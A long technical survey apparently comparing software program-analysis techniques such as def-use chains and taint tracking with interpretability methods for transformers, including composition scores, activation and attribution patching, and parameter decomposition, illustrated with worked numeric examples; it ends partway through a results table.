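Removing the single highest-scoring piece of an inhibition head from the weights generally weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, though it made little difference for one of the four heads. Replacing a head's output with a vector along the same direction could switch which name the mover head avoided. The effect depended on whether the name came first or second in the prompt, so this one-dimensional channel carries a position rather than a name.

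Merullo and colleagues also tested the same channels by giving the model a list of objects, then the list again in a different order with one object missing, and asking for the missing one. They set the outputs of three inhibition pieces by hand according to the position of the right answer, which raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. At around nine or ten objects, the intervention helped less, and the regions that stood for different list positions in the three-dimensional space of these outputs became small and fragmented.

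They found narrow channels for the query and value inputs, but not for the key input. Their method also could not compute query and key scores for models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Most current models use these embeddings. But other work has also found an advantage in using narrow directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) compared what two mover heads received from earlier heads. The known connections stood out when the signal was limited to a few singular directions, but not when it was the entire stream, where many earlier heads scored high.

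In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) turned this into an automatic tracing method that also handles rotary embeddings. For a head that attends to a given token in a prompt, they split every earlier component's write along the head's singular directions. They rank the pieces by their effect on the attention and remove them, starting with the largest effect, until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed pieces are the head's sources, most of which use a single direction. On the two-name prompts in GPT-2 small, the traced graph has 154 edges on average, compared with 639 for their previous method.

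A language model could describe many of these signals well enough to tell real examples from random ones: 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The graphs may also leave out real sources, because the procedure stops as soon as the attention is gone and gives no information about the pieces still in place.

Narrow channels also mean that one head's output can count as several writes. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) learned which singular directions a model needs for a task and found that a single mover head has several overlapping functions along different directions. A graph with one node per head merges these functions, much as an analysis of a binary merges unrelated variables if it treats every write to `r3` as a write to the same variable.

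### Scoring every pair

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extends the composition score to every possible writer and reader, including single neurons, in seven models. If the directions were random, the squared score would average 1 divided by the number of dimensions, so a typical score in GPT-2 small would be about 0.036. Between 70% and 89% of trained head pairs, depending on the model, are more than two standard deviations away from chance.

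Many pairs overlap less than expected by chance. For the value input in GPT-2 small, 65% of pairs overlap significantly less and only 25% significantly more. In the training runs that Wang followed, this pattern appeared later than the strong connections and kept growing. Wang doesn't know why it is most common for the value input.

This makes it hard to say which edges exist. Keeping every edge that is significantly stronger than chance would retain 47% of GPT-2 small's head-to-head edges. Wang instead keeps pairs that are exceptional among trained pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers, which leaves 1,051 of 28,512 edges. Whether an edge counts therefore depends on the comparison group, whereas reaching definitions give a yes or no for each chain.

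Wang tested the map by dividing its heads into clusters. One cluster of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads. Fixing the cluster's output at its average reduced the model's ability to continue a repeated random sequence by 94.7%, compared with 1.9% for a typical random set of the same size. Fixing only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8%. So the map, which Wang built without running the model, identified useful components that tests of single heads had missed.

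A second experiment is less convincing. Wang used the scores to choose two dimensions of the stream, and deleting them destroyed 82 to 96% of the copying ability in six models. But the geometric mean probability of the correct next token in ordinary text also fell, by a factor of about 5 in GPT-2 small and about 5,400 in Pythia-6.9B. A model in that state can hardly do anything, so the loss of copying is weak evidence of what those two dimensions are for.

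Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that a few directions with large weights can dominate the score. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights and measures how many dimensions two heads share. If one head writes to coordinates 1 and 2 and another reads coordinates 2 and 3, the kernel is 1. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.84 to 0.89 across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, but only -0.25 to 0.19 among the pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which are the ones a researcher would want to look at.

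The projection kernel matched the known heads of the two-name task more clearly. Wang objects that it ignores how strongly a head amplifies each direction. Both objections have some merit, and tests such as Wang's cluster experiment are a better way to settle the matter than agreement with one well-studied task.

### Where the register picture fails

In some very small models, the residual stream behaves like a set of registers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer that uses only four subspaces of its stream. If the subspaces do not overlap, each one works like an SSA variable, with one writer and no interference.

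As models grow, the residual stream soon runs out of room for each term to have its own subspace. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes the stream of a small transformer as a sum that starts with two terms, one for the token and one for its position. Each head that copies another position's stream doubles the number of terms, so there are four after one head and eight after two, each in its own subspace. After 12 layers with one such head each, there would be 8,192 terms, but a stream of 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another.

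Larger models must therefore let subspaces overlap. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream have a projection kernel of about 5.3, so even unrelated heads overlap by the equivalent of about five dimensions. In a different model, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found weak evidence that the heads in one layer read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. Overlap also produces virtual weights that have no function. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread warn that these weights can be large even between components that never interact on real text.

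Normalization creates dependences that virtual weights leave out. Before a component reads the stream, the model rescales it, in many current models by dividing every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them. For the stream (3,1,0), that divisor is 1.83, so a component that reads the first coordinate gets 1.64 instead of 3. If another component then adds (0,0,6), its virtual weight with this reader is zero, but the divisor rises to 3.92 and the reader gets 0.77, less than half as much as before. In contrast, writing to register `r2` never changes the number in `r1`.

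Elhage and colleagues leave this out of their analysis by folding normalization into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". On any one input, the scaling multiplies all contributions by the same number, so their proportions don't change. But that number varies between inputs and depends on every component that writes to the stream, so an analysis of the weights alone under-approximates the dependencies.

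The residual stream also has no fixed list of variables to trace. A processor's registers are numbered, and every instruction specifies the ones it uses. The coordinates of the residual stream are not fixed in this way, because rotating the stream and all the matrices that read and write it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If the first two coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, writer A adds (1.41, 1.41, 0) instead of (2, 0, 0), and the reader of the first coordinate now reads along (0.71, 0.71, 0). It still gets 2 from A, but the variable it reads is now spread across two coordinates.

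Singular directions are preserved under such a rotation, but each head has its own set. The directions that best describe what one head reads may differ from those for another head, and from the directions along which earlier components write. Singular directions therefore give a separate list of variables for each head, whereas a binary has one list for the whole program.

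## Choosing between reading the code or weights and watching a run

An analyst can look for dependencies by reading a system's code or weights (static analysis) or by running the system and recording what happens (dynamic analysis). Control-flow graphs, def-use chains and composition scores are static because they can be computed without running the system on an input.

Static analysis covers every input but reports more dependencies than any one run has. The def-use chains of the example program link line 6 to both line 3 and line 5. With `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, dynamic analysis links line 6 only to line 3. That is correct for this run, but an analyst who tries only positive values of `b` will never see line 5 execute, and may conclude that `b` has no effect on the output.

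Recording a run can also be difficult. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (Pei, Kong and colleagues, 2025) defines a dynamic data dependency as the link from a read to the last earlier write to the same memory location. This write is easy to find in a complete record of the run, but making that record requires adding code that logs every read and write, which slows the program down and is impossible for some libraries. A bug may also not reappear when the program is run again. In one of the paper's examples, a program changes a piece of text only if the clock shows a number of seconds divisible by 8.

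Neural networks are much easier to record than compiled programs. The same input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and a researcher can store every activation.

### How reverse engineers combine the two

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published his notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer, as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona thinks reverse-engineering a whole program is a waste of time. He wants to answer a specific question while translating as few instructions as possible. He starts by running the program on many inputs, guesses how it works inside, and looks for inputs that would distinguish between his guesses.

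The next step is to find the relevant code. Suppose an analyst wants to know where Photoshop checks its serial number. A wrong number opens a pop-up window, which the program creates by calling a function named `MessageBoxA`. The analyst uses a debugger, a tool that can pause a running program, to set a breakpoint on every call to this function, and then enters a wrong number. When the program pauses at the call, the call stack, a list of the functions in progress, shows which code led there, and the analyst reads only that code closely.

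Static clues help too. Floating-point multiplication is unusual in most code, so if the code that handles input images calls a block that does a lot of it, that block is probably decompressing an image. Yona says that beginners tend to follow every variable, while experts make educated guesses and look at details only once they know which ones matter. Experts can do this partly because their tools build the control-flow graph and much else automatically.

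Nanda compares static analysis to studying a model's weights and dynamic analysis to studying the model on various inputs. According to the notes, a large difference is that software represents its inputs in standard ways that an analyst can recognise, whereas finding the representations in a network takes a lot of work. A network also has no equivalent of the call to `MessageBoxA`, since a breakpoint on any component would trigger on every run.

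### What weights alone can show

Reading weights works best for a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs. Researchers can multiply its matrices together to turn each head into two tables. One gives the attention score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. The other gives how much attending to each earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Together, the tables contain rules such as "if the current token is 'in' and 'keep' came earlier, raise the score of 'mind'".

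With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but computing them requires no text. The tables can also reveal mistakes that nobody has observed. If a head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in", because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on the current token.

The rules can still mislead, because a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose a head gives token C a score of 0 and raises T when it reads C. It gives token B a score of 10 and writes nothing when it reads B. If C is present and all other tokens score far below 0, C gets almost all the attention and T rises. If B is present as well, C's share falls to 1/(1 + e^10), about 0.00005, and the rule "C raises T" no longer holds. Whether the rule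 matters in practice depends on how often B and C occur together, which can't be read from the weights.

MLP layers are harder to read because they apply a non-linear function between their matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied gated layers that omit this function and simply multiply two linear functions of the input. If the example network used `b` itself as the gate instead of s(b), its formula would be

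out = 1 + 2ab.

The output of such a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The weights form a symmetric matrix, which for 2ab has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are directions in the input that contribute separately to the output. Each contributes its eigenvalue times the square of the input's component along that direction. Here the eigenvalues are 1 and -1, which gives

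2ab = (a + b)²/2 - (a - b)²/2.

With `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, the right-hand side is 24.5 - 0.5 = 24. The equation holds for all values of `a` and `b`, so an analyst can use it to describe the layer exactly without running it. In a large layer, this is most useful if only a few eigenvalues are far from zero, because the analyst can then ignore the other directions.

Pearce and colleagues found that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced the accuracy of a small network that classifies handwritten digits by about 0.01%. They also tried the method on a public challenge to work out a classifier's secret rule, which was to answer "true" for images similar to a particular "1" or to its negative. A single eigenvector revealed the rule, but they had to use a bilinear version of the classifier because the method does not work on the original.

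In a six-layer language model, the researchers found a feature that promotes words such as "good" when the input contains both a negation and a feature that promotes negative words. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The example was hand-picked, and the analysis was not entirely static, because the researchers needed learned features to know which output directions to analyze in a deeper model, and those features come from running the model on data. The method also requires bilinear layers, which most current language models lack.

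### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition analyzes the weights of an ordinary network by splitting them into pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it makes sense to look for them there. In an early version of the method, each piece was as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, as singular value decomposition does.

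A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. Training removes random combinations of the other pieces, wholly or partly, and penalizes any change in the output. The combinations vary because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it.

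*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds a search for the most damaging combinations and applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition has 9,972 pieces in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token position. One pair of pieces makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one, so a graph with one node per head would have split this mechanism across several nodes.

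The decomposition is still rough. With only the needed pieces left in, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A longer search also finds combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changes the output drastically.

Parameter decomposition describes weights, but it uses runs to decide how to divide them. Even the paper's "static" measure of how strongly two pieces interact takes one statistic from data, the sign of each piece's average activation. Without that sign, the measure could not show whether the interaction usually raises or lowers attention.

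### Interference weights

Many researchers would like to read the virtual weights between learned features, but many of these weights have no function because the features' directions overlap in the residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the weights without a function interference weights and point out that they can even make the model's predictions worse.

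Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the next layer should copy each one. The virtual weight from each feature to its own copy is 1, but the weight between any two different features is the cosine of 120 degrees, or -0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the three copies receive 1, -0.5 and -0.5. Replacing negative values with zero, as many networks do, removes the error. But if features 1 and 2 are both active with a value of 1, their copies receive only 0.5 each. The unwanted weights therefore affect the result only when features occur together.

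An analyst could clean up this example by dropping every weight of size 0.5. This can fail in real models, because useful and interfering weights can be the same size. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer and rewrites its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

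Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions. For a smaller sample, they also measured whether the change makes the predictions better or worse. The weight to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest weights from "IN", and the effect was harmful. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but those with mid-sized effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

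Removing the least effective 70% of the weights lowered the typical probability of the correct next token by only about 1%, but still left around 99 million weights, over 30 times the model's parameter count. The estimates also took about 537 million tokens of text. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model needs a better set of features, rather than a better way to filter weights.

### Weights and runs together: adding small numbers

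In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) encountered interference in two larger models, an 18-layer transformer and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each model, they trained a separate network to approximate the MLP layers with features, few of which are active at once. In the 18-layer model, one feature promotes names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Graphs for single prompts were often easier to read because they include only the features active on that prompt.

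One way to reduce interference is to adjust the virtual weight V from feature i to feature j using their activations on real text:

adjusted weight = V · E[a_i · a_j] / E[a_j]

a_i and a_j are the activations, and E is the average over the text. If V is 10 but the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. If V is 0.5 and feature i always has an activation of 4 when feature j is active, the adjusted weight is 2. The adjustment made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. But the ranking depends heavily on which features are active together, so even a connection with a tiny virtual weight can end up near the top. The measure also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it.

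For addition, Ameisen and colleagues instead limited the analysis to the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They plotted where each feature was active on a grid of a and b. A feature that detects a particular sum appears as a diagonal line. They then kept only the features active on at least 10 of the prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. The resulting map for the 18-layer model had 2,931 features.

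Most of the remaining connections made sense. Some features detect one of the two numbers, or just its last digit or approximate size. They feed into "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feed into features for properties of the sum, such as its last digit being 5. For 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths, then combines them to get 95.

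The lookup step is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature received separate signals about the two numbers and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four signals, so at least one of them would also be high enough, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well as 5.

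The researchers tested the explanation by suppressing features during a run of 36 + 59. When they suppressed the feature for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the original tens digit. When they suppressed the feature for a last digit of 9, it answered 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92. So the separate paths seem to be real, but the explanation does not predict every answer.

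Runs helped the researchers choose and interpret the features, and the weights showed how these features connect across all the sums. The researchers also avoided the main weakness of dynamic analysis because they could run every prompt in this small domain, which is impossible for ordinary text.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines reading the weights with running the model, and does not need such a small domain. To describe a feature, its tool WeightLens finds tokens with unusually strong connections to the feature, then runs the model on each token and keeps those that activate it. For features that respond to particular tokens, these descriptions match or beat those of existing methods. For features that depend on context, the weights can be misleading, so a companion tool analyzes activations on real text.

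### Why static analysis rules out so little

Static analysis is useful for programs largely because it can rule out parts of the code. If no chain of dependencies leads from a function to the output, the analyst can ignore that function for every input. This almost never works in an ordinary transformer, where nearly every weight is nonzero, so researchers need to run the model on data to find out which connections it uses.

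In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made static tracing more informative by training models whose weights are mostly zero. In the sparsest, about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero. One model learned to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person could inspect all 41, whereas a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 connections.

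Understanding a circuit also helped predict a failure. One model detects nested lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

At equal prediction accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Turner and colleagues point to a replication by Drori that found that small, readable circuits from sparse models could misrepresent what the model computes.

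Gao and colleagues still used examples of each task to find their circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each weight does without choosing a task first, so it can cover weights that are not part of any known circuit.

### Which one to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the question is about all inputs or only some. To show that a program can never send a password over the network, an analyst has to read the code, since the next run may take a different branch. The weights of an ordinary neural network seldom support a conclusion about all inputs. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bilinear layers might allow similar conclusions by bounding the combined effect of all the weights that an explanation leaves out.

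Watching a run is the better way to start on a question about one output. Learned features leave less of a network's run to examine, since only 88 of the 10 million features in the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model are active at an average token. Questions about a general behaviour usually require both watching runs and reading the code or weights, as in the addition case.

| Question | Where to look | Sign of a wrong choice |
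|---|---|---|
| Can this input ever affect that output? | Code, or weights if most are zero | Almost everything appears connected |
| Where did this particular output come from? | A recorded run | The answer lists parts that were inactive or skipped |
| How does the system produce a general behaviour? | Runs to find the relevant parts, then code or weights to see how they connect | The explanation changes with each new set of examples |
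| What will happen on unfamiliar inputs? | Code or weights for a prediction, then runs to test it | The prediction relies on connections that have no effect when tested |

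## Measuring influence: taint tracking, gradients and patching

A recorded run contains every value the system computed, but it does not show which of them affected the output. Program analysts usually use taint tracking to find out. Interpretability researchers instead change a value inside the network and measure how much the output changes, or estimate that change from gradients.

### How taint spreads through a program

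To set up taint tracking, an analyst chooses the sources (the data that receive a label), the propagation rules (how labels pass from value to value) and the sinks (where the tool checks for labels). Under the usual rules, a copy has the labels of the original, and the result of an arithmetic operation has the labels of both operands. Constants have no labels, so writing a constant to a register clears the register's labels.

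Schwartz and colleagues give an example in which a program reads a number, doubles it, adds 5 and jumps to the resulting address. The source is all user input and the sinks are jump targets, because an attacker who can choose where a program jumps can take it over. If the user enters 20, the program computes a tainted 40 and then a tainted 45, and the tool stops it before it jumps to 45. The check can come late, though, because an attacker may overwrite a function's return address long before the function returns, and the program keeps running until the tool checks the address at the return.

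Tools can also give each source its own label. Clause, Li and Orso (2007), in *Dytan*, describe a tool for x86 binaries that keeps a set of labels for every register and every tainted byte of memory. Suppose an analyst labels the inputs of the example program A (for `a`) and B (for `b`):

| Line | Labels if b = 4 | Labels if b = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: r1 = a | r1 has A | r1 has A |
| 2: r2 = b | r2 has B | r2 has B |
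| 3: r3 = 2 * r1 | r3 has A | r3 has A |
| 5: r3 = 0 | skipped | r3 has none |
| 6: out = r3 + 1 | out has A | out has none |

The A labels are right in both runs, since `a` affects the output only when `b` is positive. The B label never reaches the output, even though `b` determines which result the program returns. This is an implicit flow, and detecting it requires extra rules for branches.

Real instructions complicate the rules. The x86 instruction `push` stores a register's value in memory and also moves the stack pointer, the register that marks where the next pushed value will go. The stored value should get the original register's labels, but the stack pointer should not. Registers also overlap, so a label on the 32-bit register `eax` must also apply when the program reads only its lower half, `ax`.

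Taint tools can report too many dependencies or too few, errors that Schwartz and colleagues call overtainting and undertainting. Compilers often zero a register by XORing it with itself. The result is always zero, but the plain rule keeps the label, as it would for `x = a - a`. Dytan and some other tools recognise this idiom, but they cannot list every such case in advance. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of `s = a + b` followed by `t = s - b`. The rule for each line is correct by itself, but together they label `t` with `b`, although `t` always equals `a`. Such errors build up as a program runs, so more and more values are labelled. Yan and Yin surveyed several taint systems and found that every one either missed real flows or reported false ones.

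Static taint analysis can take hours on a large program. To save time, analysts often summarise what each library function does with tainted data, but mistakes in these summaries cause the analysis to miss flows. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) use a language model to generate a candidate summary, for instance that data from a web request may reach the log and nothing else. A separate program then tries to prove that no other flow is possible. It found a proof for 93% of the functions covered by 97 candidate summaries. The proofs leave out implicit flows, so a function that returns one of two fixed error messages depending on secret data would still pass the check.

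### Why every token taints every later one

In the example network, out = 1 + 2a · s(b), the multiplication gives the output the taint labels of both `a` and `b`, whatever their values. With `a` = 3, `a` contributes 5.89 to the output when `b` is 4 and 0.0003 when `b` is -10, but the output has the same labels in both cases.

Attention makes taint labels spread even further in a transformer. A head computes its weights with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so no weight is exactly zero. Each head therefore mixes in a little from every earlier position, and after one attention layer every token has the labels of all the tokens before it. Some layers attend only to a limited number of earlier tokens, but several of them in a row reach further. Later components don't remove the labels, because they add to the residual stream and cannot overwrite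 it.

Many programs now let a language model read emails or web pages and then act on them. A security rule might forbid text from strangers from determining who receives a payment. But if the model has read any such text, plain taint rules label everything it writes afterwards as tainted, and the program either blocks useful work or ignores the labels. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this taint explosion.

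Many of the labels are false for practical purposes. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt templates from 2,103 families of open-source repositories (each family is a repository and its copies), filled in with plausible values. The model's answer showed no sign of having used between 12% and 14% of the inserted values. To identify such values, a method has to measure how much each input affects the answer.

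### Replacing one value at a time

Activation patching measures this by experiment. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one relevant way, such as a name, and store the activations from both runs. They then run the first prompt again, replace one component's value with its value from the second prompt, and let the later layers recompute. The change in the output is the component's effect:

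effect = M(a') - M(a)

Here a is the component's original value, a' is the replacement, and M is whatever the researchers measure at the output, often the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Researchers usually divide the effect by the difference in M between the two runs. If M is 3 on the first prompt and -2 on the second, a patch that lowers M from 3 to 1 accounts for 40% of the difference.

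In the example network with `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, replacing `b` with -1 lowers the output from 6.89 to 2.61, an effect of -4.28. The method needs one new run for each component, so testing all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small takes 156 runs after the first two.

A patch tests only one alternative value, so it can make an important component look unimportant. If the second run had `b` = 3 instead of -1, the effect would be only -0.18. Xu and colleagues saw this problem when they replaced values in prompts. Among the cases where the model was most confident, they found 84 real dependencies where one replacement left the answer unchanged but another changed it.

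Patching also misses information that is present twice, because the model can use the second copy when the first is patched. Xu and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with whole pieces of a prompt. They scored each piece by how much removing it lowered the probability of the model's answer. A real dependency scored higher than an irrelevant piece of text at least 92.9% of the time on all four models. After they added two more copies of the relevant text, this fell to between 54.0% and 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

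### Replacing a value along one route

Activation patching shows a component's total effect on the output but not the route the effect took. Path patching replaces the value along only one route, so one later component receives the new value while everything else that reads the original component still receives the old one.

Suppose an earlier component in the example network produces a number c, and the network sets `a` = c and `b` = c + 1. With c = 3, this gives the usual 3 and 4. Replacing c with -2 makes `a` equal to -2 and `b` equal to -1:

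| Which input receives the new c | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.89 | 0 |
| Only a | -2.93 | -9.82 |
| Only b | 2.61 | -4.28 |
| Both | -0.08 | -6.97 |

The effects of the two routes add up to -14.10, about twice the effect of changing both, because a change in `a` matters less once `b` has partly closed the gate. Gates are one reason why path effects do not, in general, add up to the total effect.

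Path patching can also separate an attention head's choice of which positions to read from and the information it copies from them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the whole state of the residual stream but kept the attention weights fixed at their old values. This preserved 90% of the effect, so only a small part depended on changes in the attention weights.

Testing a single edge takes one new run, so testing every edge of GPT-2 small would take about two hours, as calculated earlier. Larger models have more edges and take longer per run, so researchers often estimate each edge's effect instead of measuring it directly.

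### Estimating patches from a gradient

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each internal value changes slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the size of the replacement:

estimated effect = (a' - a) · ∂M/∂a

If a is a vector, the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One backward pass, which works backwards from the output through all the layers, gives the gradient for every component. The number of runs therefore does not depend on how many components or edges there are:

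| Method | Runs for heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small | Runs for all its edges |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2 + 156 | does not separate edges |
| Path patching | not needed | 2 + 32,491 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |

For an edge, the change is the difference in what the earlier component writes, and the gradient is taken at the later component's input.

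In the example network, the gradients at `a` = 3 and `b` = 4 are

∂out/∂a = 2 · s(b) = 1.96

∂out/∂b = 2a · s(b) · (1 - s(b)) = 0.106

The estimate for `a` is exact because the output is linear in `a` when `b` is fixed. Changing `b` from 4 to -1 gives an estimate of -5 × 0.106 = -0.53, but the true effect is -4.28, about eight times as large.

This is a saturation error. At `b` = 4, the sigmoid is almost flat, so a small change in `b` barely affects the output, but a large decrease moves `b` to the steep part of the curve. Starting from `b` = -1 gives a different error, because the gradient there is 1.18 and the estimated effect of raising `b` to 4 is 5.90 instead of 4.28. For the same pair of inputs, the estimate can make a gate look negligible or too important, depending on which input the researcher starts from.

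Attention saturates in the same way. If a token has an attention weight of 0.001, the gradient of that weight with respect to the token's score is also about 0.001, so the token looks irrelevant. But raising the score by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, would increase the weight to about one half. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Kramár and colleagues noted in 2024 that attribution patching misses saturated attention.

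### Adding up gradients along the way

Saturation is easy to repair if we take the gradient at several points between the old value and the new one and average it. As the number of points grows, the result approaches the true effect. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, an established method for scoring a network's inputs. For the change in `b` from 4 to -1:

| Where the gradient is taken | Estimated effect |
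|---|---|
| Only at b = 4 | -0.53 |
| Only at the midpoint, b = 1.5 | -4.47 |
| At 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and -0.5 | -4.31 |
| Everywhere in between | -4.28 (exact) |

Evaluating the single gradient at the midpoint removes most of the error here. *Whose Effect Is It?* also found that midpoint gradients give estimates close to the true effect for patches at the last step before the output.

To get the exact effect of one component with this repair, we have to move that component alone, which takes several runs, while activation patching gives the same answer in one. The repair saves time only if all the components move together from one prompt's values to the other's and share the same few runs, but then it no longer measures the effect of changing each component alone. In the example where c falls from 3 to -2, moving `a` and `b` together assigns -7.41 of the change to `a` and +0.44 to `b`. These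 add up to the correct total of -6.97, which the path effects did not. But `b` now appears to raise the output slightly, although changing `b` alone lowers it by 4.28. This happens because `a` becomes negative along the way, and closing the gate on a negative number raises the output.

### How accurate the estimates are

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists as an open question whether this kind of approximation is adequate. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the errors are structured enough for researchers to find and correct many of them.

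*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error in attribution patching into a quadratic part, which comes from the curvature of the output at the starting point, and a smaller remainder. Computing the quadratic part takes one extra calculation similar to a backward pass. The result can be used to correct an estimate or to flag it as unreliable.

The correction helps less when the gate is badly saturated. In the example, the quadratic part is -1.28, which improves the estimate from -0.53 to -1.81, still less than half the true effect. The remainder is larger than the quadratic part because the curve is nearly straight as well as nearly flat at `b` = 4, so a local calculation captures little of the steep part further down.

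*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) combines estimates with real patches. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Using real patches for those four would remove most of the error and take four runs, provided the researchers can identify them in advance. This seems the more promising approach for saturated gates, since curvature doesn't make a real patch less accurate.

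### Gradients for ordinary programs

Researchers have also applied gradients, a tool from neural networks, to ordinary programs. A taint label does not measure how much an input matters. In `y = 8*a + b/8`, both inputs taint `y` equally, but a change in `a` has 64 times the effect of the same change in `b`.

Neutaint (She et al.) runs a program on many inputs, trains a small neural network to predict the values at the sinks from the input bytes, and uses that network's gradients instead of propagation rules. Because the network learns only the overall relation between inputs and results, it can learn that `b` has no effect on `t` in the example above.

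On six programs, Neutaint identified the most influential bytes of input files with an average accuracy of 68%, about 10% better than the next-best tool and in roughly a fortieth of the time. But its gradients describe the trained network, which may not match the program in detail.

Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients*, instead compute gradients through the program. Most program operations work on whole numbers and have jumps or flat stretches where ordinary derivatives are useless. The method therefore tries each operation at a few nearby inputs and uses the change in the result in place of an ordinary derivative. The distance between these inputs depends on the derivative computed so far, which lets the method detect when two operations cancel out.

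Suppose a program multiplies `x` by 4 and then takes the remainder after division by 4. The result is always 0, so it does not depend on `x`. Taint tracking still reports a dependency because each operation uses its input. The chain rule also gives the wrong answer, a derivative of 4 × 1 = 4, because the remainder has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. The new method uses the multiplication's derivative, 4, as the interval for testing the remainder. Starting from 0, it tests 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, gets 0 each time and correctly reports a derivative of 0. If the program multiplied by 2 instead, the first test would give a remainder of 2, and the method would report a dependency.

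Ryan and colleagues compared their tool with DataFlowSanitizer, a taint tool built on the same software, on seven programs that read files. They used each tool to identify which input bytes affect the values that branches depend on. To determine the real dependencies, they changed each byte to ten other values and recorded what changed, counting only runs that followed the same path. In the table, "correct" is the share of reported dependencies that were real, and "found" is the share of real dependencies that the tool reported.

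| Program | Taint: correct | Taint: found | Taint: F1 | Gradient: correct | Gradient: found | Gradient: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minigzip | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
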